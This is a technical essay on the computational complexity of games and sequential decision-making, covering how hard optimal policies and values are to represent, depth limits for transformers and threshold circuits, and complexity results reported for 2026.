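With one player, finding the reachable cycle with the best average takes polynomial time. This also makes claims about the two-player game easy to check. A strategy for the high player can prove that this player can secure an average of at least 5, because fixing that strategy leaves a one-player problem in which a computer can find the opponent's best reply. A strategy for the low player can prove the opposite in the same way. The problem is therefore in both NP and co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. It is unlikely to be NP-complete, because NP and co-NP would then be equal.

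Simple stochastic games have the same status. They combine the gates described above, with one player moving at some positions, the opponent at others, and a coin flip determining the move at the rest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists several other turn-based games with chance that are polynomial-time equivalent to them.

In October 2026, two groups found quasipolynomial algorithms for these games. On an input of size n, such an algorithm takes about n to the power of some power of log n steps, which is slightly more than polynomial and far less than exponential. OpenAI released its algorithms on October 6 in a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) described the release the next day. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the algorithms as covering mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. In a parity game, the winner depends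 on whether the largest number that appears infinitely often is even or odd. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) dates a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games alone to 2017.

The other algorithm comes from *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), which treats the values of d states as a point in a d-dimensional cube. With discounting, one round of the Bellman equation moves any two points closer together, as measured by their largest difference in any coordinate. Only the point with the correct values stays where it is. Repeating the equation leads to that point, but this can take about 1/(1 − γ) rounds for each constant-factor gain in accuracy, which is about a trillion rounds if γ is 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰.

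Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the correct point and shrink it. For each coordinate, their algorithm finds one of the two opposite faces that can safely move inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. The width falls to 7/8 each time, so 52 rounds make the cube a thousand times narrower. To choose the faces, the algorithm solves smaller problems with half as many coordinates. Their answers are reliable only when the correct point is very close to a face, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over many of them. The total work is at most

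(log(1 / ((1 − γ) · ε)))^(C · log² d),

where ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. The best earlier bound had an exponent of about √d · log d.

Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm might instead come from linear programming, the problem of maximizing a sum subject to linear constraints. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI found a linear programming algorithm whose number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026) explains that such an algorithm would solve mean-payoff games in polynomial time if it were also combinatorial, as are many methods that move from corner to corner of the region the constraints define. A fast method for linear programming is therefore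 not enough to show that mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time.

A mean-payoff game can be hard to solve even when the value of every position is known. Suppose the high player is at position b and can stay there, earning 0 forever, or move to position a, where the low player can stay for 0 or move back. Each move between a and b gives the high player a payoff of −1. Both positions have value 0, so the two options at b look equally good. But if the high player always moves to a, the low player can always move back, and the average payoff is −1. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game without them. In a discounted game, comparing values one step ahead is enough to find an optimal strategy.

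### Is sequential decision-making inherently serial?

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that progress on many important problems, including sequential decisions, requires more steps in sequence and not only more parallel computation. They call a problem parallel if polynomial-size threshold circuits can solve it with depth at most a fixed power of log n, where n is the input size, and inherently serial otherwise. Being inherently serial is a stricter condition than being outside TC0. The cup game, for example, counts as parallel because it needs only logarithmic depth. The hypothesis also relies on the common belief that some problems in P are inherently serial. If that belief is correct, every P-complete problem is inherently serial.

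Liu and colleagues' argument covers both finding a policy and carrying one out. A common way to find a policy is to adjust a network towards actions that led to higher total reward. This requires estimates of the total that are correct on average. The reward at step 500 depends on the state at step 500, which depends on the state before it. Even a row of cells that each update according to their neighbours can simulate any computer, so in general there is no way to skip ahead to a later state. Running many episodes in parallel reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make each episode shorter. For carrying out a policy, they construct decision processes in which even approximately optimal policies are inherently serial.

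The argument about rewards depends on a succinct description. A row of n cells has 2ⁿ patterns, and no polynomial-size circuit can list them all. If the states are listed, a circuit can record where each one leads in one step, then skip ahead by combining these records in pairs, as in the cup game. This also works with chance if the policy is fixed, because probabilities combine the same way.

It also finds optimal plans when nothing is random. In each round, the circuit computes the best total reward for going from any state to any other by trying every state as a midpoint. With 1,000 states, each round takes a billion additions, but they can all happen at once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that listed decision processes without randomness can be solved very quickly in parallel, so these sequential decision problems are not inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition.

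The method fails when choice and chance occur together. The best actions in the first half of an episode then depend on the value of each possible midpoint, which the circuit must first work out from the second half. Solving listed processes with chance is P-complete, and the hypothesis is well supported for them. For Sokoban or chess, Liu and colleagues accept that the total amount of computation may be a greater obstacle than the order in which it must be done.

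They also cite experiments. In the board game Hex, programs played better when they searched more positions before each move, but this does not separate the effect of more sequential steps from that of more total computation. In a simulated humanoid control task, networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed networks with 4 layers of 4,096 units. This is better evidence for depth, since the deeper networks were much smaller, but it shows only what training achieved and does not rule out a shallow network that would do as well.

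Computing values and choosing actions are different tasks, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Feng and Zhong describe decision processes built from logic circuits. Computing the optimal values of these processes is P-complete, but an AC0 circuit can choose the optimal action in every state. The machine owner's rule is similarly easy to follow without knowing how much it will earn.

A small change to the game where the player moves through a circuit's gates can make choosing the optimal action hard as well. Suppose no route includes more than k coin flips. If the circuit outputs 0, the player's chance of earning 1 is at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Let the player choose at the start between playing and taking a guaranteed payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Playing is optimal exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so finding the optimal first action is enough to solve a P-complete problem. However, a wrong choice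 may lower the player's expected payoff by as little as 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

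## Which optimal policies a shallow network can represent

Suppose a constant-depth threshold circuit can translate any instance of a question outside TC0 into a state in some family of decision problems, and the optimal action in that state gives the answer. Then no fixed-depth network can act optimally in every problem of the family. One forward pass is also a constant-depth threshold circuit, so if such a network existed, combining it with the translation would give a constant-depth threshold circuit that answers the question. No such circuit exists, because the question is outside TC0.

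The argument applies only to problems that grow with n, because a lookup table can hold the optimal action for every state of a single finite problem. Any given network must make mistakes at infinitely many values of n, because if it made them at only finitely many, a circuit could correct them with a table. But the mistakes may not begin until n is very large.

The translation must be shallow, because a deeper one could answer the question itself and write the answer into the state, making even a trivial policy appear hard to compute. The optimal action must also be strictly better than the alternatives. If actions tie, an optimal policy may choose any of them, so the answer can't be inferred from its choice.

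The cup game meets these conditions because the list of rearrangements is already the player's history and needs no translation, and because only one cup earns a point. For this game and most others, theorists believe but have not proved that the question lies outside TC0.

### Deciding whether a formula can be true

The cup player's difficulty comes from hidden information, but a policy can be hard to represent even when everything is visible and nothing is random. Feng and Zhong prove this with a process built from logical formulas. Each formula has n variables, u1 to un, and n clauses. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with OR, and the formula is true if all its clauses are true.

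The player receives a formula and first chooses whether to give up or go on. Giving up earns 0.5. A player who goes on sets the variables to 0 or 1, one per step, and then earns 1 if those values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. Both rewards arrive at step n + 2, so giving up does not bring an earlier reward.

Going on is optimal exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether one exists is the problem 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. With n = 3, the formula might be

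(u1 or u1 or u1) and (not u1 or not u1 or u2) and (not u2 or not u2 or u3).

The first clause is true only if u1 is 1. The second then requires u2 to be 1, and the third requires u3 to be 1. If the last literal is "not u2" instead of u3, the third clause requires u2 to be 0, which contradicts the other two.

| Last literal | Settings that make the formula true | Value of going on | Value of giving up | Optimal first action |
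|---|---|---|---|---|
| u3 | u1 = u2 = u3 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | go on |
| not u2 | none | 0 | 0.5 | give up |

Changing one of the nine literals reverses the optimal action. This formula is easy to check because no clause contains more than two different literals, so fixing one variable can force the value of the next. But such a chain can run through all n variables, and deciding formulas of this kind is NL-complete, so even this task is too hard for a fixed-depth network if TC0 and NL differ. When a clause has three different literals, ruling out one still leaves a choice between the other two, and no known polynomial-time algorithm handles every such formula.

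The rules of the process are much simpler to compute than its optimal policy. To compute the reward, a circuit looks up the values of all the literals in parallel, applies OR within each clause and applies AND to the results. To compute the next state, it changes one variable and increases a counter. Both computations are in AC0, so a fixed-depth network can predict every step of the process correctly and still be unable to choose the right first action.

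Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal policy is NP-complete with a reduction that changes the input formula very little. It adds clauses that are always true, such as (u1 or not u1 or u1), until the formula has the required size. If TC0 and NP differ, no perceptron or transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the optimal policy. The transformer in this result receives the state as 4n + 1 tokens (13 in the example above): the 3n literals, the n current values and the counter.

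A similar decision process exists for every NP-complete problem. At each step, the player makes one of the guesses for a nondeterministic machine that solves the problem, and the player earns a reward of 1 if the machine accepts.

Feng and Zhong compare the formula to road and weather conditions that a driver cannot change, and the variables to what the car can control. If the destination is out of reach, turning back at once is better than trying to get there. The comparison explains the rewards, but it is not evidence that real journeys resemble the hardest formulas.

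The process also shows little about depth in particular. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can choose the first action correctly for every formula, even if it works through millions of steps in sequence. The same is true of the later actions. A polynomial-time policy that set every variable optimally would find a setting that makes the formula true whenever one exists, so running it for n steps and checking the result would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

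### When the environment does the sequential work

In Feng and Zhong's circuit-value process, the optimal actions are much easier to compute than the optimal values. The player receives a logic circuit with n nodes, including its fixed inputs, and every node's value starts as "unknown". Each action names a node. If the values that the node depends on are known, the environment computes the node's value and writes it into the state. The only reward is 1, which the player receives after n such steps if the output node has the value 1.

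One optimal policy names the lowest-numbered node that is ready but still unknown. This computes all n nodes in n steps. If the circuit outputs 1, the player earns the reward, and if it outputs 0, no policy can earn anything. The policy is in AC0 because a constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can check in parallel which nodes are ready and still unknown, then pick the lowest.

The circuit (1 OR 0) AND (0 OR 0), for example, has seven nodes: four inputs, two OR gates and one AND gate. The player names their values in order, ending with 0. To know at the start that the game is worth 0, the player would have to evaluate the whole circuit, and evaluating circuits in general is P-complete. The policy doesn't have to evaluate the whole circuit at once because the state records each intermediate result.

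Suppose the player could also quit for a payoff of 0.5 before naming any node. Continuing would then be optimal exactly when the circuit outputs 1, so choosing the first action would be P-complete, while later actions would be as easy to choose as before. This variant isolates the effect of depth, because a computer can find the optimal first action in polynomial time by evaluating the gates one after another, but a fixed-depth network cannot find it for every circuit if TC0 and P differ. A wrong first action lowers the payoff by 0.5, whereas in the game with coin flips and a guaranteed payoff the loss could be almost zero.

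The variant is hard only because the player must commit before the environment has computed anything. If the player could wait until the end to give up, the optimal policy would be to compute every node and then give up if the output is 0, which is again in AC0.

### Learning actions and learning values

Feng and Zhong prove that computing the optimal values of actions is at least as hard as computing an optimal policy if the number of actions is at most polynomial, because a shallow circuit can find the best action by comparing all the values at once. The values can also be much harder to compute than the policy, as in the circuit-value process.

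However, an agent can act well without knowing the true optimal values. In the circuit-value process, a network that assigned 1 to the lowest-numbered ready node and 0 to all others would choose the same actions as the optimal policy. The limit applies to a network trained to output the true optimal value in one pass, without first writing out intermediate results.

Feng and Zhong suggest a hierarchy in which the rules of a process are easiest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal values. They accept that the hierarchy does not always hold. If a process has very complicated transitions but no rewards, every policy is optimal and every value is 0, so only the rules are hard to represent.

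Earlier papers had compared the complexity of only rules and values. In 2020, Dong, Luo and colleagues measured a function's complexity by its number of linear pieces. They constructed processes whose rules have a constant number of pieces but whose optimal value function needs exponentially many. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024) used circuits instead, in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*. The rules of their processes are in AC0, but a constant-depth circuit for the optimal values needs exponential size. This result needs no unproved assumption because it relies on the majority function, which is provably outside AC0. Relying on majority also limits what the result shows about neural networks because, as Feng and Zhong point out, a perceptron with a few layers can compute majority and therefore represent the optimal values in these processes.

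Feng and Zhong also tested their hierarchy on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole, and moving a cheetah, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. They trained an agent on each task and used it to generate 30,000 to 300,000 examples. Then they trained perceptrons of various sizes to predict the next state, the reward, the agent's action and the value. In every configuration, the error was largest for the value, smaller for the action and smallest for the next state and the reward.

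This matches the predicted order, but it is weak evidence for the theorems. The tasks have a fixed size, so the experiment does not measure how the difficulty grows with n. The perceptrons also had to copy a policy that came from a fixed-depth network, so a fixed-depth network can represent it. The errors measure how hard each function was to learn from the examples.

### Processes with no short policy at all

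Extra layers would let a network solve the variant of the circuit-value process. For some other processes, however, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* that no polynomial-size circuit is enough, whatever its depth.

Allender and colleagues studied decision processes that have a succinct description. A state consists of n bits, and the next value of each bit depends only on the action, chance and a constant number of current bits. Earlier results had shown that computing a good policy from such a description is hard, but they left open the possibility that each process has a short policy that is difficult to find. Allender and colleagues constructed a family, with a single process for each n, in which good policies have no short description.

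The construction uses a conversation between a verifier, which has polynomial time and can flip coins, and a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover claims that an input x of length m has a certain property. The verifier sends random challenges, the prover replies, and after polynomially many steps the verifier accepts or rejects. If the claim is true, the prover can reply in a way that makes the verifier always accept. If it is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ, whatever the prover replies. By 1990, complexity theorists had proved that every problem in PSPACE has such a conversation.

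In the decision process, the agent plays the prover and sends one bit at a time. The state is the verifier's complete memory. The agent's action has no effect at steps where the verifier flips a coin or computes. The agent earns a reward only if the verifier accepts. The optimal expected reward is 1 for a true claim and nearly 0 for a false one.

Allender and colleagues discount rewards, which would normally make a reward at the end of a long conversation almost worthless. The verifier accepts only at a fixed step T, so they cancel the discount by setting the reward there to 1/γᵀ, which is worth exactly 1 at the start. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the reward is about 23,000. Capping it at 1 would leave the ratio between any two policies' values unchanged, but every policy would be worth very little at the start.

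The proof assumes that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can solve, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length. Suppose that a polynomial-size circuit could always earn at least one hundredth of the optimal reward. One could then test a claim by having the circuit play the prover in 100 conversations and judging the claim true if the verifier accepts at least once. For a true claim, each conversation succeeds with probability at least 1/100, so all 100 fail with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a false claim, the chance that the verifier accepts in any of them is at most 100/2ᵐ. Repeating the test makes it as reliable as needed, and a polynomial-size circuit can carry out the repeated tests. PSPACE would then be contained in P/poly, which contradicts the assumption.

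The same proof works with any polynomial a(n) in place of 100. For any polynomial limit on circuit size, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit within the limit earns more than 1/a(n) of the optimum. In the 3-SAT process, by contrast, a player who always gives up earns at least half the optimum. Under a stronger assumption, Allender and colleagues prove that polynomial-size policies cannot guarantee more than an exponentially small fraction of the optimum. They also note that the family can be chosen so that every such policy does badly in a non-negligible share of states.

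Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* uses a different assumption to prove a related result, that some processes have policies that take more than polynomial space to write down. The assumption is that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes starting with P and NP, has infinitely many different levels. Allender and colleagues' result differs mainly in covering approximately optimal policies.

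Allender and colleagues' theorem applies to any network of polynomial size, however many layers it has or however long it is trained. An agent can still play optimally by searching when it acts. The search needs only polynomial memory, as in a chess game with a polynomial limit on moves, but it may take exponential time.

### Planning problems with small policies

Processes built from circuits and conversations show that hard policies exist, but not which ordinary planning problems have easy ones. In *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) work out what network size is sufficient for a given planning problem.

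Relational networks, such as graph neural networks and transformers, receive a list of objects and the relations between them, and use the same weights for any number of objects. A network's breadth is the largest number of objects that any one of its stored features can refer to. A network of breadth 2 stores facts about single objects and pairs of objects, but not triples. With fixed depth and breadth, a relational network can compute what a fixed logical formula can express by counting objects and using "there is" and "for every". Everything such formulas can express is in TC0.

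Mao and colleagues derive policies by working backwards from the goal. Suppose the goal in Blocksworld is to clear block B, which has block A on it. The agent must first clear A, then free its hand, then lift A. While freeing its hand, it must keep A clear, or it might put the block it is holding back on A. The problem's regression width is the number of earlier achievements the agent must protect in this way, which here is 1.

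If the width is a constant k, and the conditions can be achieved in a fixed order without making the plan longer, the search takes time roughly proportional to Nᵏ⁺¹, where N is the number of possible facts. A problem with fifty blocks has about 2,600 possible facts, such as "A is on B" or "A is clear", so a width of 1 gives about 7 million combinations of a goal and a condition to protect. A relational network of constant breadth can carry out this search, but its depth grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

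The network can be shallower if a simple test of the state identifies which condition to work on next, without comparing alternatives. Its depth then depends on how many times the agent must replace a goal with a subgoal before reaching one it can achieve immediately. If each goal splits into several subgoals of similar size, this number grows only logarithmically with the plan's length.

Mao and colleagues applied this analysis to six standard domains, with a single fact as the goal.

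| Domain | Task | Conditions to protect | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | carry balls between rooms | 0 | constant |
| Logistics | deliver packages by truck and plane | 0 | grows |
| Rover | collect samples and send back data | 0 | grows |
| Elevator | take passengers to their floors | 0 | grows |
| Blocksworld | rearrange towers of blocks | 1 | grows |
| Sokoban | push crates onto marked squares | no fixed number | grows |

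In Gripper, a robot moves a ball by going to it, picking it up, carrying it to the other room and putting it down. A few facts about the robot and the ball determine each action, however many other balls there are. In Logistics, a truck may need a route through a network of cities, and the number of links in the route grows with the map.

These depths come from Mao and colleagues' method of building the network, so a growing depth does not by itself prove that a shallow network must fail. But the impossibility argument does apply to clearing a block in Blocksworld, because the problem of deciding whether point s comes before point t in a chain whose links arrive in scrambled order can be reduced to it. Each point becomes a block that stands on the previous one, and the link just above t is removed. This leaves two towers, one with t on top and one with the last point of the chain on top.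 (If s or t is the last point, the answer is obvious.) An agent that has to clear s in as few moves as possible must begin by lifting the top block of the tower that contains s, and that block is t exactly when s comes before t. The chain problem is complete for L, so if TC0 and L differ, no fixed-depth transformer can always clear a block in the fewest moves.

Clearing the block eventually is much easier. A shallow policy can pick up any clear block that stands on another block, put it on the table and repeat. It may dismantle every other tower first, but it always succeeds.

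Mao and colleagues found much the same behavior in trained networks. One network had three layers and the other had n/10 + 3, where n is the number of blocks. They trained both on problems with 10 blocks, then tested them on larger ones. Both cleared the required block every time, but with 50 blocks the three-layer network took 15.7 steps on average, while the deeper one, which then had eight layers, took 3.5.

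In a simplified version of Logistics, too little depth left most large problems unsolved. One network always had three layers, and the other had n/5 + 1 layers for n cities. At 10 cities, the largest training size, both had three layers and solved every problem. At 50 cities, the three-layer network solved only 23% of problems, while the other, with 11 layers, solved all of them. The networks and training problems were small, but the comparison is informative because both networks had the same depth at 10 cities.

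Depth also mattered in a task that required looking only two steps ahead. The agent had to choose three objects in turn, each matching the one before. To choose the first, it had to know which second objects could be followed by a suitable third. A one-layer network succeeded 20% of the time with 10 objects and never with 50, while a two-layer network always succeeded.

Scarce resources can rule out a small policy. If an agent has plenty of space, it can put an object down almost anywhere and still reach its goal. But in Sokoban, a crate in the wrong place can block a corridor permanently, so the right place for one crate depends on the plans for all the others. Mao and colleagues expect the same difficulty when an agent can carry only a few items or a robot has to plan its movements in a crowded space.

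Having several goals can also make an optimal policy harder to represent, because the best order depends on how the goals interact. If any successful plan is acceptable, an agent in Logistics, Gripper, Rover or Elevator can achieve one goal at a time.

*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) studies general policies, which solve every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects. Because the available actions change with the objects, the paper's graph networks classify moves from one state to another as good or bad instead of selecting actions. Such a policy solves every problem if each state before the goal has a good move and good moves never lead to a dead end or a loop.

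"Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods" reports that reinforcement learning can produce policies that generalize almost as well as those from exact combinatorial methods. The remaining failures occurred mainly because some domains need distinctions that graph neural networks cannot express, and because in others a general policy cannot be optimal. Blocksworld, for example, has general policies, but finding a shortest plan there is NP-hard, so none of them can be both fast and optimal unless P = NP.

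Ståhlberg and colleagues addressed the first cause by adding derived facts to the input, and the second by changing the costs that the network learns to minimize. A derived fact, such as "X is somewhere above Y" in Blocksworld, follows from other facts. With this relation in the input, a shallow network can clear a block in the fewest moves by lifting the clear block somewhere above it, because the sequential work of following the tower is done before the network runs. However, unless P equals NP, no derived facts computable in polynomial time would let a shallow network give shortest plans for every arrangement of towers.

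## What is proved and what is assumed

Some impossibility results for fixed-depth networks have complete proofs, while others depend on conjectures that two complexity classes differ. Some apply only when the network uses the same weights for inputs of every length.

| A fixed-depth network cannot always … | Basis | Holds if each length may have unrelated weights? |
|---|---|---|
| follow a ball under two cups, if the network is limited to AC0 | proof | yes |
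| compose L functions with L layers, if it is narrow and each token sees only earlier ones | proof | yes |
| recognize unsolvable Sokoban levels of every size | proof | unknown |
| follow a ball under five cups | TC0 ≠ NC1 | yes, if non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1 |
| clear a block in the fewest moves | TC0 ≠ L | the same, for L |
| decide whether to quit the circuit-value process | TC0 ≠ P | the same, for P |
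| choose the first action in the 3-SAT process | TC0 ≠ NP | the same, for NP |

If TC0 and NC1 differ, the other three conjectures in the table are also true, because L, P and NP all contain NC1. The 3-SAT result depends only on the weakest of the four conjectures, so it could hold even if a shallow circuit for the five-cup game were found.

### Two cups and AND/OR circuits

In each round of a two-cup game, the dealer either swaps the cups or leaves them alone. The ball ends where it began exactly when the number of swaps is even. In the early 1980s, Miklós Ajtai and, independently, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute this parity, even if each input length has its own unrelated circuit. Transformers limited to AC0, such as those with unique hard attention, therefore cannot play the two-cup game optimally for every number of rounds.

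Johan Håstad later found how large the circuits must be. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) gives this bound as 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) for a circuit of depth d, where c is a constant. If c were 1, a depth-three circuit for n = 1,024 rounds would need about 4 billion gates. The best circuits for the task have a size of the same form, so only the constant in the bound can be improved. Circuits that can also use majority gates do not need to be this large.

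### One set of weights for every size

For transformers in TC0, there is a proved limit on a harder problem. Suppose Sokoban has an extra button, which the player may press before the first move to declare the level unsolvable. Pressing it earns 0.5. A player who goes on earns 1 for solving the level and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and no limit on moves. No transformer with a fixed number of layers and a single set of weights can make this first choice optimally on levels of every size. The proof has four steps:

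1. Pressing the button is optimal exactly when the level has no solution. A transformer that always chose optimally would therefore decide whether any given level is solvable.
2. One forward pass of this transformer is a uniform TC0 circuit, and uniform TC0 lies inside L. A machine with memory proportional to log n could therefore make the same decision.
3. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and a machine with logarithmic memory can carry out the reductions. It does not have to store the translated level, because it can recompute each part when needed. It could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE, and L would equal PSPACE.
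4. L does not equal PSPACE, by the space hierarchy theorem, which Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved in 1965.

The space hierarchy theorem states that machines with substantially more memory can solve more problems. The proof uses diagonalization to construct a machine D whose input is the text of a program followed by any amount of padding. D runs the program on that input, using memory proportional to the input's length, and then gives the opposite answer. If the program needs too much memory or runs long enough to be in a loop, D stops and answers "no". With enough padding, any program that uses only logarithmic memory can finish within D's memory limit. D's answer therefore differs from that of every such program on at least one input, so the problem D solves is in PSPACE but not in L.

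The same reasoning applies to any PSPACE-complete planning problem with a suitable option to give up, including planning with rules over n yes/no variables. A similar argument applies to chess on an n-by-n board, because P and EXPTIME are known to differ. For chess, even a polynomially long chain of thought would not be enough for optimal play.

The argument does not extend to problems in P or NP, because nobody has proved that L differs from either class. The space hierarchy theorem also separates NL from PSPACE, so at least one of the inclusions of NL in P, P in NP, and NP in PSPACE must be strict, but nobody knows which.

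The argument also fails if each level size may have its own unrelated weights. Those weights could contain information that no machine with logarithmic memory can compute, so step 2 no longer holds. Diagonalization doesn't help either, because D can give a different answer from a program only by reading the program's finite text, and an infinite list of unrelated circuits has no such text.

In *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow explains that theorists cannot even show that non-uniform TC0 doesn't contain NEXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with lucky guesses allowed. NEXP contains EXPTIME, so no theorem rules out a separate shallow circuit of polynomial size for perfect chess on each size of board. Fortnow would be incredibly surprised if such circuits could solve even every problem in P. This uncertainty also applies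 to an agent retrained for each board size, because training uses far more than logarithmic memory.

### A proved limit for decoders

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that holds for any weights and doesn't rely on a conjecture. It applies to decoders, in which each token receives information only from earlier tokens. Most large language models are decoders.

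The prompt for the task contains L tables, then a starting point, then a list of instructions. The tables appear in reverse order of use. The table for step 1 maps the starting point to a new point. Each later table gives the next point for every combination of current point and instruction. The network has to output the final point.

The last token sees the whole prompt and can look up one step per layer. The earlier tokens could save it some layers by combining tables in advance. For example, tokens in the table for step 2 can see the table for step 3. But they cannot see the instructions, which come later, so they would have to prepare for every possible instruction, and a narrow network cannot pass on that much information. Chen and colleagues prove that L layers are not enough if

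(attention heads) × (numbers per head) × (bits per number) ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a narrow decoder can do the task.

The proof counts only the bits that tokens can exchange and places no limit on the computation at each position, so the result covers any choice of weights. But the bound is very weak at realistic sizes. For a two-layer network with 4,096 16-bit numbers at each position, the left side of the inequality is 65,536, or 2¹⁶, and the right side is n^(1/256). The theorem therefore applies only to prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens.

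The task is also easy for other shallow networks. For any fixed L, a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can compose the tables. An encoder, in which tokens can also attend to later ones, needs only about log L layers. Chen and colleagues show that proving similar bounds for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Their own proof doesn't require one because it relies on the one-way flow of information in decoders.

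### How far the threshold-circuit bounds fall short

To prove that the five-cup game is too hard for every fixed-depth transformer, theorists would have to show that no constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can multiply permutations. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, gives the best known bound for circuits of any constant depth. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to tell whether the number of ones is odd or even. For a million input bits, and leaving out constant factors, this gives:

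| Depth | Exponent of n | Wires needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 10.8 million |
| 5 | 1.012 | 1.19 million |
| 10 | 1.00015 | 1.002 million |

A circuit needs at least a million wires to read a million bits, and at depth 10 the bound is barely above that minimum. Ruling out polynomial-size circuits would require a bound that grows faster than every power of n.

However, a slightly stronger bound for the right problem would be enough. Suppose constant-depth circuits could multiply n permutations using n^10 wires. One could then divide the list into blocks of n^0.01 permutations and use a circuit of this kind on each block. Each block would take n^0.1 wires, so the n^0.99 blocks in the first round would take n^1.09 wires. Each round would shorten the list by a factor of n^0.01, so 100 rounds would leave a single permutation. The full circuit would be 100 times as deep, which is still constant,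 and would have at most 100 · n^1.09 wires.

A proof that multiplying permutations takes at least n^1.1 wires at every constant depth would also rule out constant-depth circuits with n¹⁰ wires for the same problem. Splitting the product into smaller blocks extends this to any other power of n. In 2010, Eric Allender and Michal Koucký used this kind of argument to show that if evaluating logical formulas takes at least n^(1+ε) wires at every constant depth, for some fixed ε above 0, then TC0 and NC1 are different.

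Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that even a bound of the 1997 form would be enough to separate NC1 from TC0, if it applied to an NC1-complete problem and held with 2.41 replaced by every constant above 1, however close to 1. With 1.1, for example, the exponent at depth 10 would be 1.39. The problem cannot be telling odd from even, because that is in TC0.

One reason for the lack of progress is the natural-proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s. Many lower-bound proofs provide an efficient test that most random functions pass and all functions with small circuits fail. But small TC0 circuits appear able to compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If these functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, no proof of this kind can show that a problem lies outside TC0.

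The same problem arises when we study neural networks directly. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* shows that a few standard network units can simulate a threshold gate. Proving that constant-depth networks of polynomial size cannot compute some yes/no function is therefore at least as hard as proving the same for threshold circuits. No strong lower bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three.

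### The complexity results of 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory, but the results most closely related to shallow circuits leave the table's four conjectures open.

The biggest surprise for believers in hardness conjectures was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial times

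2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

This still grows faster than any polynomial, so 3-SAT may well lie outside P. The method does not speed up every NP problem, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. None of the table's limits on shallow networks relies on the hypothesis. But many researchers had relied on it elsewhere, so its failure is a reason for some caution about other unproved hardness conjectures.

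OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection*, shows that coin flips add no power to a machine with logarithmic memory. It does not show whether such a machine can solve more problems than a shallow circuit. The limits on agents that choose actions partly at random don't depend on this proof, because theorists already knew that machines with logarithmic memory and coin flips cannot solve every problem in PSPACE.

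OpenAI improved a decades-old bound for AND/OR circuits of depth three. Li and Zhong then raised the exponent in the bound for any fixed depth d ≥ 3 from about n^(1/(d−1)) to about (n · log n)^(1/(d−1)), for functions other than parity. Both results apply to AC0 and do not cover circuits with majority gates.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports a proof by the AI company Anthropic that such circuits need size at least 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c > 0, to compute the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. This bound grows faster than any polynomial in n, while circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant.

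Boolean circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic circuits, because they can inspect the individual digits of a number, whereas algebraic circuits can only add and multiply. Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even its closest Boolean counterpart, which concerns circuits of depth about (log n)². Proving that counterpart would have shown that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent.

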